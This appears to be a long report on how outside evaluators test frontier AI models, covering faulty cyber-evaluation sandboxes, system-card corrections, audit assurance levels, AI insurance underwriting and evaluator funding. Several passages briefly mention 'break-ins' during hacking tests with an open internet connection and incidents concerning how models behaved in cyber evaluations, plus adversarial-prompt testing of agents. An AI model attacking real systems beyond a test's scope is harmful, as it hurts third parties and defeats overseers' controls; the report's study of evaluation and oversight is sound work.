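Astra's "Critical" rating does not seem to have depended on Irregular's findings either, since Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's findings agreed with OpenAI's rating in July but gave little support to its rating in September, and OpenAI's own tests seem to have determined the rating both times.

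By then OpenAI had retired VulnLMP and both tests behind Sol's "High" rating, two of the three because models had become too good at them. So nobody can compare Astra with Sol on the tests that decided Sol's rating. Irregular's three suites and three public benchmarks continued, so outside tests may matter more for comparing models over time than for rating any one model.

### The same model with different scores

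Irregular's September results for Astra include figures for Sol as a baseline, and they differ from the ones in the July card.

| Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) |
| FrontierCyber, Hard challenges | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% |
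| Atomic, network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 56% | 51% |

Sol's FrontierCyber score rose by more than half, and its success rate on Hard challenges nearly tripled, while its Atomic scores fell. Irregular said it compared Sol and Astra on "the same benchmark snapshot", so it probably tested Sol again on a newer set of challenges. Neither company explained the differences. Irregular may have added easier challenges, improved its harness or used a different version of Sol. The higher FrontierCyber score would probably not have changed the July rating, since Sol solved no Elite challenge either time.

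The drop from 11 scenarios to 10 in CyScenarioBench is more suggestive. Between the two reports, Irregular disabled the evaluation involved in the break-ins. If it removed one scenario that Sol had solved in July, the count would go from 7 of 11 to exactly 6 of 10. OpenAI has not named the model or the set of tests in its own break-in, but it described an exercise with a fictional target. That sounds more like CyScenarioBench, which consists of scenarios, than FrontierCyber, which uses real products. The connection is still a guess, because evaluators drop old tasks for many reasons, and the change in the Atomic scores suggests that Irregular reran more than one suite.

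### How an error travels forward

An open internet connection can raise or lower a model's score. The model might download a tool or find a hint that makes the task easier, or it might spend hours attacking a real company that does not have the flag. So a reader who learns that a test had this fault cannot correct for it by lowering the score.

A wrong score also distorts how much the next model seems to have improved. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, which is four times Sol's July score but about two and a half times its September score. Irregular avoided the problem by using matching results for the two models. If it had reused the July figure, Astra's improvement would have looked much too large even though nothing was wrong with Astra's own test.

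Readers can also reach the claim through later documents. In August, OpenAI published a safety document for an updated version of Sol in ChatGPT. It links to the July card, which contains Irregular's original numbers.

Auditors, insurers and regulators could also cite a card, and whether they repeat an error in it depends on what they vouch for. If an auditor attests only that OpenAI commissioned an outside hacking test before releasing Sol, the attestation would be true even if every score from the test were wrong. An attestation that the evidence justified the "below Critical" rating would be more useful, but the auditor would have to examine the test runs to support it. A customer who sees only "independently assessed" on a certificate might not know which of the two attestations the auditor made.

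#### Do labs correct their cards?

Labs do correct some errors, including small ones. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview after one day to match the latest version of a report from Eleos AI Research, an outside group. It also updated its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after two days to credit an outside organisation's contribution to a virology test. The labs list these changes in dated change logs, so a lab that wants to correct an outside result can do so easily.

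After the break-ins, neither lab said publicly whether its published results needed correcting. When Anthropic described its incidents in July, it did not say whether any published score came from the faulty environments or whether it had rerun the tests. OpenAI did not answer these questions in August either. The web version of the GPT-5.6 card still had the original text on Irregular in late August, although OpenAI had added results from an unrelated security test on August 3. As of November, Irregular had not added a correction notice to its own report about Sol.

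There may be no correction because the faulty scenario never contributed to a published number. But readers cannot tell whether that is the reason or whether somebody forgot to make a correction or decided against it. A one-sentence note in the change log would have told them.

The incidents did affect what Anthropic wrote about risk. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". That uncertainty concerned how models had behaved during cyber evaluations, and it does not show whether their scores were right.

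OpenAI wrote in its Astra card that Irregular "reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access". Readers needed to know this, and the July card had nothing like it in its section on Irregular. But "reported" attributes the assurance to Irregular, and OpenAI does not state in the card whether it checked. Irregular's own post on Astra has no statement about internet access, so a reader can trace the assurance only as far as OpenAI's paraphrase.

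The Astra card also omits a condition from Irregular's post when it lists browsers among the systems that Astra attacked successfully. Irregular explained that it had switched off one of the browser's main defences, so the flaw that Astra found would not by itself give an attacker full control under ordinary settings. The card does include Irregular's finding that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, which partly makes up for the omission.

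### Run records and the retrospective right

Anthropic had to search its transcripts for affected runs and at first missed the January case, which suggests that it had no list of the runs with an open connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident, and that this search showed how much work it can take to find out.

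The SC Media commentary on AI testing contracts proposes a cheaper method. For every run, the evaluator would keep a dated record of:

- the version of the test environment or harness
- the network access that was actually in effect
- the list of targets
- the model and its safeguard settings
- whether other customers shared the same systems
- where to find the stored evidence.

The commentator compares this to the records companies keep when they change live software, which show what ran, how it was configured and who approved it. The proposed list for AI tests leaves out the approver. It would be worth adding, because Irregular sometimes opens an internet connection on purpose, and a client would want to know whether someone had approved the connection or no one had noticed it.

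The records would support two contractual rights for the client. The first would require the evaluator to notify the client of a serious fault in any system the client's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test. Many contracts now require notice only when an incident touches the client's own data or work. The second, the "retrospective right", would let the client ask the evaluator to identify which of the client's past runs had used the faulty configuration. The evaluator could answer without revealing anything about its other customers.

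If Irregular had kept such records, it could in principle have given Anthropic a list of exposed runs in July, including the January ones. It could also have given each of the other labs its own list, so that they could check whether any of those runs had contributed to a system card. Without records, according to the commentary, the evaluator has to reconstruct what happened from logs that may have expired and configurations that somebody changed without noting which tests they affected.

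This is an opinion column in the trade press, not an industry standard, and the idea has weak points. The record has to state the network access a run actually had. Irregular's clients believed the connection was closed, so a record copied from the test plan would have been wrong in the cases that mattered. The evaluator would need to try the connection at the start of each run and record the result.

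Storing transcripts also creates a security risk, because those from a successful hacking test can contain working attacks on products that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Keeping them for years helps later investigations but increases the risk of theft. An evaluator could keep the short configuration record for a long time and delete the transcripts sooner, but a client might then learn that its runs were exposed without being able to find out what its model did.

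The right would also belong only to the client, so someone who chose a model based on its system card would still depend on the lab to publish a correction. If a card printed an identifier for the exact version of each outside test, an evaluator that found a fault could name that version in a public notice, and any reader could check whether it matched the one in the card. The GPT-5.6 card has no such identifier, and the closest thing in it is the number 197.

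### What level of assurance do current reports reach?

Better records would make a result easier to trace, but they would not show how thorough the evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier lab deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly to the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
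| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine its systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best current assessments therefore reach AAL-1, and ordinary ones may fall short of it. Embedded assessments could come closer to AAL-2, but besides having access, an AAL-2 auditor has to examine the company as a whole and check what the company tells it.

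An evaluator that reaches a model only through an API normally has to trust that it is testing the model the lab intends to release. Irregular's published results could not confirm that OpenAI had given it access to that model, so readers of the card must also trust OpenAI on this. There is no evidence that OpenAI gave Irregular access to a different model.

Brundage and colleagues also describe what a full audit should involve. Comparing Irregular's work on Sol with that standard is a little unfair, because Irregular set out to measure hacking ability, not to audit OpenAI. But the comparison does show how much of an audit is missing when a lab cites a test like this one.

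| | What a full audit would involve | Irregular's evaluation of Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms | Misuse for hacking |
| Subject | The whole company, including internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions | One model |
| Access | Model internals, training, company records and staff interviews, as needed | Ran the model on tasks; no other access described |
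| Timing | Regular reviews, with extra ones after major changes or incidents | Tests before release, with new baseline figures in September |
| Independence | Disclosure of financial ties, and rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | No payment or approval terms in its report |
| Method | Criteria that the auditor chooses, and procedures that others can repeat where feasible | Irregular's own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat |
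| Reporting | A standard format that includes the level of assurance | A blog post and a short section in OpenAI's card |

Irregular does well by using its own tests rather than just rerunning OpenAI's. It does badly on repeatability, partly because it has good reason to withhold the details. Attackers could use them, and future models could learn the answers.

In their audit proposal, Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For a hacking test, "the environment had no internet access" would be an obvious assumption to list. Once Irregular discovered that this was false for some runs, every finding from those runs would have lapsed until someone checked it, and the labs would not have had to decide whether to say anything. The scheme needs something like the commentator's run records, because a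 finding cannot lapse if nobody knows which environment produced it.

A higher assurance level would not necessarily reduce the dependence on a few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit firm subcontract work or join a consortium when it lacks some of the necessary expertise. A firm auditing OpenAI at AAL-2 could check the company's records, interview its staff and question its reasoning about "Critical" far more thoroughly than any reader of the card could, but it might well hire Irregular to run the hacking tests.

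## Do the insurers of AI companies depend on the same evaluators?

So far, no insurer seems to have said publicly that it prices policies on results from Irregular, METR or Apollo Research. Insurers that look closely at AI systems mostly test them in-house or rely on a separate group of certifiers. If an insurer did rely on Irregular's tests, a faulty test could cost it money directly, because it would have to pay claims on a risk it had wrongly judged to be good.

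Underwriters, who decide whether to cover a risk and at what price, need different evidence for the two kinds of customer that buy this insurance. A frontier lab wants cover for whatever its models might do anywhere in the world, while a bank that uses one of those models in a chatbot wants cover for that chatbot's mistakes.

### What the labs can buy

The biggest AI companies have ordinary policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, but might owe far more than these would pay. Insurers that specialise in AI put the potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, a reinsurer, which means it insures other insurers, covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the labs are willing to buy billions of dollars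 of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Anthropic has said something similar to investors. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reported that the company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. National Law Review quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Outside evaluators could help with the expertise but not the capacity. Companies going public usually list many risks, so the warning is not evidence that an insurer has turned Anthropic down.

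The risk section takes up about 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that section, Anthropic acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Press accounts quote no warning about relying on outside evaluators, though the section could contain one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi mentions embedded evaluators only to say that Anthropic will go ahead with them.

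OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for losses. Anthropic could also pay for large losses itself, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A $50 million policy would add less than 0.04% to that amount.

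A lab may still want a small policy because it shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to put money behind that judgement. Hindustan Times reported that insurers sell specialty policies to the major labs partly to reassure regulators and investors. Underwriters often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, which the article calls a "de facto audit", but it does not identify who runs them. A lab could attach Irregular's report to its insurance application, but nothing public shows that any lab has done so.

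Test results could also matter after an insurer has sold a policy. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal report of a safety problem to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix a problem an evaluator found, but also a reason to prefer that it not be recorded.

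Some of the proposed alternatives to ordinary insurance would make shared evaluations more important. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, suggests that frontier developers might form a mutual to insure one another against catastrophic losses. Each lab would want to know how risky the others were before agreeing to share their losses, and the easiest way to find out would be to have one evaluator test them all.

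### From application to claim

Underwriting is better documented for businesses that use AI. Scarratt, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, told The Royal Gazette that an underwriter can study lawsuits to estimate how often claims occur and how much they cost, or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

The customer first submits an application describing its business and its AI system, and many underwriters review nothing else. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve, a technology company can buy standard errors-and-omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes, with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll software company.

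A specialist insurer then tests the system or asks for a certificate. Munich Re examines how the customer built the model, what training data it used, and how it monitors and updates the model. It also reviews performance data, such as stress-test results and how much performance varies over time and between groups of cases (Prosiegel 2023, *Insuring AI*).

Munich Re then sets the price, using past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose a software company guarantees that its fraud detector will make errors in no more than 5% of cases each month. If the detector's monthly error rate has stayed close to 3%, Munich Re will rarely have to pay. A guarantee for a second detector that also averages 3% but swings between 1% and 6% would cost more to insure.

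The insurer also writes exclusions and conditions into the policy. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. When the customer makes a claim, the insurer checks whether the loss falls within those terms.

The insurers differ most in what they examine before setting a price.

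| Insurer | Evidence before pricing | Who produces it | What the policy is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | How the customer built the model, and its performance data | The customer supplies data, which Munich Re analyses | Losses when a model misses its guaranteed performance; also some lawsuits |
| Armilla | Evaluation and certification of the AI system | Armilla | Liability for errors, harmful outputs and the actions of AI agents |
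| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Tests and an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 | AIUC runs the tests; an approved firm does the audit | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Testudo | The base model's provider, the application and the business, plus US lawsuit data | Testudo | Claims by outsiders over AI-generated outputs |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers share risks. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, and its underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Testudo's limit is $9.25 million, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*.

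Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that Testudo can give a quote within an hour. That is too little time for tests like those Irregular or SecureBio run. Testudo's price takes account of which company made the underlying model, so a lab's safety record could influence it. But an underwriter could judge that record from lawsuits against the lab, without reading a system card.

The labs' evaluators are mostly absent from this market because they test for dangers such as hacking, whereas an underwriter insuring a bank's chatbot needs to know how often it will misquote an interest rate and what each mistake will cost. The bank's own records are a better guide to that than anything in METR's report on the same model.

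### One standard, several auditors, one tester

AIUC comes closest to basing insurance on a formal outside assessment. It sells standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers or moving money. Its AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls for risks such as data leaks, harmful outputs and unauthorised actions.

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards and documents and helps the customer close them. It then attacks the agent with adversarial prompts to check whether the agent leaks data, invents facts or uses tools it should not. An auditor examines the evidence and reports on whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman (2026), the first firm approved to do these audits, says it collects the audit evidence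 while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

An agent that passes the audit could get better insurance terms. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to the better rates that drivers get for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

AIUC writes the standard, helps customers meet it, tests and certifies their agents, sells those customers insurance, and approves the auditors. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of that incentive depends on how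 AIUC shares losses with Beazley, the insurer behind its policies.

The customer's choices also affect the result. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can decide which products to submit and which tools and data to include. The company also chooses the auditor. Zeltser points out that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of quick and easy audits have damaged the credibility of SOC 2, an older security attestation.

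More auditors are joining. BSI, the British standards body, offers the operational part of the audit, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional approval. A customer unhappy with Schellman can therefore use another auditor, but AIUC will still run the technical tests. In this respect AIUC is more like Irregular than Schellman, because if its tests miss a kind of attack, they could miss it for every certified agent, whichever firm did the audit.

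AIUC also has personal ties to a frontier lab and an evaluator. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor in AIUC. Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, and another AIUC founder, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer. AIUC could therefore certify an agent built on Anthropic's Claude while an Anthropic founder has a financial interest in AIUC. That is a potential conflict of interest, but these ties don't show that Anthropic controls AIUC or that METR shares unpublished results with AIUC.

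### Which evaluators do insurers use?

The best evidence suggests that insurers use different certifiers from the labs' evaluators. AIUC ties its insurance to its own tests and an outside audit, and Armilla includes a system certification with each policy. One overlap is Schellman, which audits for AIUC and issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. If Schellman lost its reputation, both Anthropic and AIUC would have a problem. But other firms could replace it in either job, so this dependence is much weaker than the labs' reliance on Irregular.

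Munich Re has also worked with Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute that develops ways to test and certify AI. The institute isn't one of the evaluators that recur in the labs' system cards.

The closest documented link between insurers and the labs' evaluators comes from a reinsurance broker, Gallagher Re. Its head of cyber security, Pocock, cited UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability when introducing a paper on restricted AI models. Gallagher Re's clients could learn of the result that way, but a broker arranges cover without carrying the risk itself, and citing a test as background is very different from using it to set a premium.

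No insurer seems to have described using system cards to set prices. Insurers could easily do so, since the cards are free and Testudo already asks which company made the base model. An underwriter who used them would depend indirectly on the evaluators whose results the cards report, but for now this dependence is only an inference.

There is also no public record of insurers directly using results from METR, Apollo Research or Irregular. METR lists labs and public bodies among its partners, but no insurer. Insurers rarely publish their underwriting files, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none of them uses these results. One of Testudo's backers is also called Apollo, but Atrium, another backer, makes clear that this Apollo is an insurance firm unrelated to Apollo Research.

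Some people in insurance complain of the opposite problem, that underwriters have no independent evaluations to depend on. Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that results from Armilla and AIUC are not independent because both firms also sell the insurance. Underwriters need evidence that connects test scores to the frequency and size of losses, and Proeve had seen no public demonstration of such a connection. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that ...".

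The newest models can be especially hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Gallagher Re asked how insurers could price the risk of a model closed to independent scrutiny, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). UK AISI did test Mythos, but an insurer would have had to depend on UK AISI's judgement.

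Insurers have tried to do without testing before. Cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Proeve recalls that applicants answered yes but half the time had not set it up properly. Insurers began checking only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Much AI underwriting still relies on similar questions about approval procedures and human oversight.

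Customers and insurers also have reasons to avoid a closer look. Customers fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute, and an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may be liable itself. Proeve therefore wants an independent organisation, like a credit rating agency, to measure AI risk. This would probably give underwriters better information, but they could all come to rely on the same organisation. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensing several verification bodies, which would help only if they did not all use the same tests.

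### One wrong assessment, many policies

An insurer can withstand a few unrelated misjudgments of risk because it sells many policies and most customers don't have losses. But when many policies rely on the same assessment, one mistake in it can make all of them riskier than they looked. Insurers call this exposure to many claims from one cause "accumulation."

The effect is easy to calculate for n equal policies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, a measure of how far losses typically stray from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policies' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the insurer's total loss is the sum of the n separate variances, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one policy with another, counting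 both orders:

Total variance = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 unrelated policies, the variance is 100σ² and the standard deviation is 10σ. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 100σ² × 10.9 = 1,090σ², and the standard deviation is about 33σ.

| Number of policies | Total standard deviation, no correlation | Total standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 | Per policy, no correlation | Per policy, correlation of 0.1 |
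|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2σ | 4.4σ | 0.32σ | 0.44σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 33σ | 0.10σ | 0.33σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 318σ | 0.03σ | 0.32σ |

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer, because the uncertainty per policy keeps shrinking. If losses on different policies have a correlation of 0.1, that uncertainty never falls below about 0.32σ. An insurer that grows from 100 policies to 1,000 barely reduces its uncertainty per policy, but its possible losses become nearly ten times as large.

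A shared test could easily produce a correlation that high. Suppose one certifier clears 100 companies' agents, and there is a 5% chance that its test has missed a serious flaw. Each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a year if the test is sound and a 21% chance if it has missed a flaw. These figures are invented, like the evaluator failure rates used earlier.

The average chance of a claim is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.02. The covariance between two companies' claims is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.0019. The variance for one company is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the correlation is 0.0019 / 0.0196, or about 0.097.

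If every claim costs $10 million, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year if the test is sound and $210 million if it is not. An underwriter who trusts the test will charge for one claim a year when the true average is two. The mistake would be hard to spot from past claims. There is a 95% chance that the test is sound, in which case claims will be consistent with the low price. Claims will be just as low if the test is flawed but nobody exploits the flaw for a few years.

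If the insurer split the policies equally between two certifiers with independent tests, it would expect 11 claims instead of 21 when one test was bad. However, the chance of at least one bad test would almost double, as it does when labs use separate evaluators.

Different certifiers would not help much if all 100 agents ran on the same lab's model. A bad update could affect all of them at once, even if every test had been accurate when it was run. Trout and colleagues warn that concentration among a few model providers threatens insurers with correlated losses. To indicate the possible scale, Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. Pocock adds that developers who chase the same benchmark scores may make their models more alike, which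 would increase the risk of correlated losses.

For now, shared models are probably a bigger accumulation problem for insurers than shared evaluators. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Rosanes's summary of a report by Trout and colleagues, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Underwriters usually wrote these policies without any evaluation of the AI, so a faulty evaluation could not have misled them. AIUC, which led the report, would profit from demand for specialist cover, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write it. The broker Aon gives the same figure for AI risks generally, but an Aon executive also helped write the report, so this may not be independent confirmation.

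### What limits and exclusions do

Limits reduce the size of each loss. In the example above, lowering the limit from $10 million to $5 million would cut the expected cost of a bad year from $210 million to $105 million. But the insurer would also collect less in premiums, and the claims would be just as likely to arrive together. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports that insurers often cap the first layer of cover at about $5 million to $10 million for harder risks and are raising attachment points, the amount a loss must reach before a further layer starts to pay. The article attributes these changes partly to large court verdicts, so fear of AI is not the only reason.

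An aggregate limit caps the total an insurer will pay one customer under a policy. Chaucer and Armilla offer a package with at least $25 million of cover for AI liability and a separate $10 million for cyber losses, with rules agreed in advance for incidents that involve both. The separate limits prevent a large AI claim from using up the customer's cyber cover, but a hundred customers could still claim in the same month.

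To control accumulation risk, an insurer has to limit how much cover it sells to customers who share a model or a certificate. It first needs to identify those customers, and most application forms for ordinary insurance were not designed to collect that information. Munich Re has studied how errors in different models can be correlated, and its *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* mentions using the company's research in accumulation controls.

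Exclusions can remove the shared cause altogether. In January 2026, an optional exclusion for generative AI became available in the standard forms that many US insurers use. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion only lets an insurer use it, so this figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

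An insurer that excludes AI does not need to know whether any test was right, but its customers must bear the risk or buy cover elsewhere. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would increase disputes. It plans to recommend that clients switch insurers if theirs excludes AI. Marsh represents buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

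Narrower exclusions tie coverage more closely to what has been assessed. For example, a policy that covers only a declared model does not insure a later version that nobody assessed. This is sensible for the insurer, but labs update models often, and a customer may not notice that an update has taken its product outside the policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, that exclusion could apply to most products built on a frontier model.

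### When the evaluation proves wrong

A mistaken assessment affects claims least under Munich Re's performance cover. Munich Re compares the model's measured performance with the guarantee, and can settle without a lengthy investigation, according to Reinsurance News. The customer doesn't need to prove that anyone tested the model badly. If Munich Re overestimated the model at the start, it charged too little and bears the loss.

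Liability insurance claims are easier to dispute. If an AI agent sends one customer's private data to another and the victim sues, the insurer will check whether it was the declared agent and whether an exclusion applies. The insurer may then ask why the agent failed after passing its assessment.

If the policyholder misled the insurer, for instance by claiming that a person approved every message, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. If the policyholder was honest and the evaluator made the mistake, the insurer would normally have to pay and could then try to recover the money from the evaluator. Its chances would depend on the evaluator's contract and on whether a small evaluator had any money to recover. In AIUC's case, the same firm ran the test and sold the cover, so it would be helping to investigate its own work. Claims over AI are still rare, and no dispute of this kind seems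 to have become public.

It may also be impossible to tell whether the evaluation was wrong or the agent changed afterwards. Li points out in *The new liability surface of AI agents* that agents leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently when a task is repeated. Zeltser writes that an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and the exact model versions covered. A dated record of each test would help an insurer answer this question as much as it would help a lab correct a system card.

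An insurer that learns of a faulty test before any claims arrive has few good options. It can warn customers and ask them to fix the flaw the test missed, which may be difficult if the flaw is in a lab's model. It can raise the price or refuse cover at renewal. Until then, it has to honour every policy it sold based on that test, unless the policy allows it to cancel.

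## Who pays evaluators, and who controls what they see and publish?

Frontier labs and evaluators have few of each other to work with, but a lab can usually manage without an evaluator for longer than an evaluator can manage without labs. METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR could no longer study that company's unreleased models, and the other four companies could not make up for the loss. The company could still release its next model based on its own tests, though outsiders would have less reason to trust them.

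### Where the money comes from

Four of the best-known evaluators get their money in very different ways.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What labs provide | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Access and free use of models | Keeping donors interested and labs cooperative |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Access and fees | Winning repeat work |
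| Irregular | Venture capital and customers | Access and business | Growing fast enough for investors while keeping a few large customers |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Access | Staying useful to a government that also wants good relations with the labs |

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large institutional funding, which came through an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

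METR has tightened its rules on donations from lab employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR still accepts free model access from the labs, which Barnes also listed as a reason why it was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

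The free access can be worth a lot. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. With its new funds, METR could probably have paid for this itself. But it also needed a higher limit on how much text it could process per minute, which donors cannot grant. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold over the investigation.

Donor funding also creates pressures. People who give money because they fear AI may be more willing to fund alarming research than reassuring research, and the ICML study found that the same few funders supported many evaluations. UK AISI wants METR to review AISI's July incident, which would mean METR judging one of its own funders. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

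Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries, and says it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments outside its evaluation contracts from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

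These rules prevent a lab from paying for a particular answer, but Apollo still knows that a disappointed client may not come back. Its published rules don't limit how much of its income can come from one client. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so it may also have investors to satisfy.

Investors put $80 million into Irregular in 2025. Venture capital pays for equipment and staff before the fees come in, so a young firm can afford to lose a client. But investors eventually want a return and may sell the company to get it. The buyer could be a lab, which might drive away the firm's other clients. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, some of Scale's customers that competed with Meta reportedly pulled back. Irregular's report on GPT-5.6 Sol did not state who paid for the work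 or how much.

UK AISI depends on the British government rather than on labs' fees or a donor's approval. Ministers could cut its budget, and the government has other reasons to stay friendly with AI companies. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community*, a critical essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, points out that the institute has partnered with Google DeepMind, and quotes a description of the partnership as part of the company's broader collaboration with the government on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress".

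### Control over access and timing

All four evaluators need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, and the lab can attach conditions. In an early statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its first tests informal pilots and said companies had not yet formally committed to giving it access. According to the ControlAI adviser's essay, METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that none of its work up to then had provided meaningful oversight. Under its non-disclosure agreements, METR had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

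METR can now publish much more, but it still restricts what its staff say. Under its confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) published in part, they are not to comment on labs based on non-public information. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret by elimination. These rules are sensible for people who handle the secrets of several competing labs, but they mean that a METR employee's silence about a lab is not a sign that all is well.

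The ControlAI adviser's essay goes further, claiming that insiders at evaluation organisations say they can't publicly criticise AI companies without losing access to the companies' models. The insiders are anonymous, and the essay gives no example of a lab cutting anyone off. But the fear of losing access could deter evaluators from criticising labs even if no lab has ever done this.

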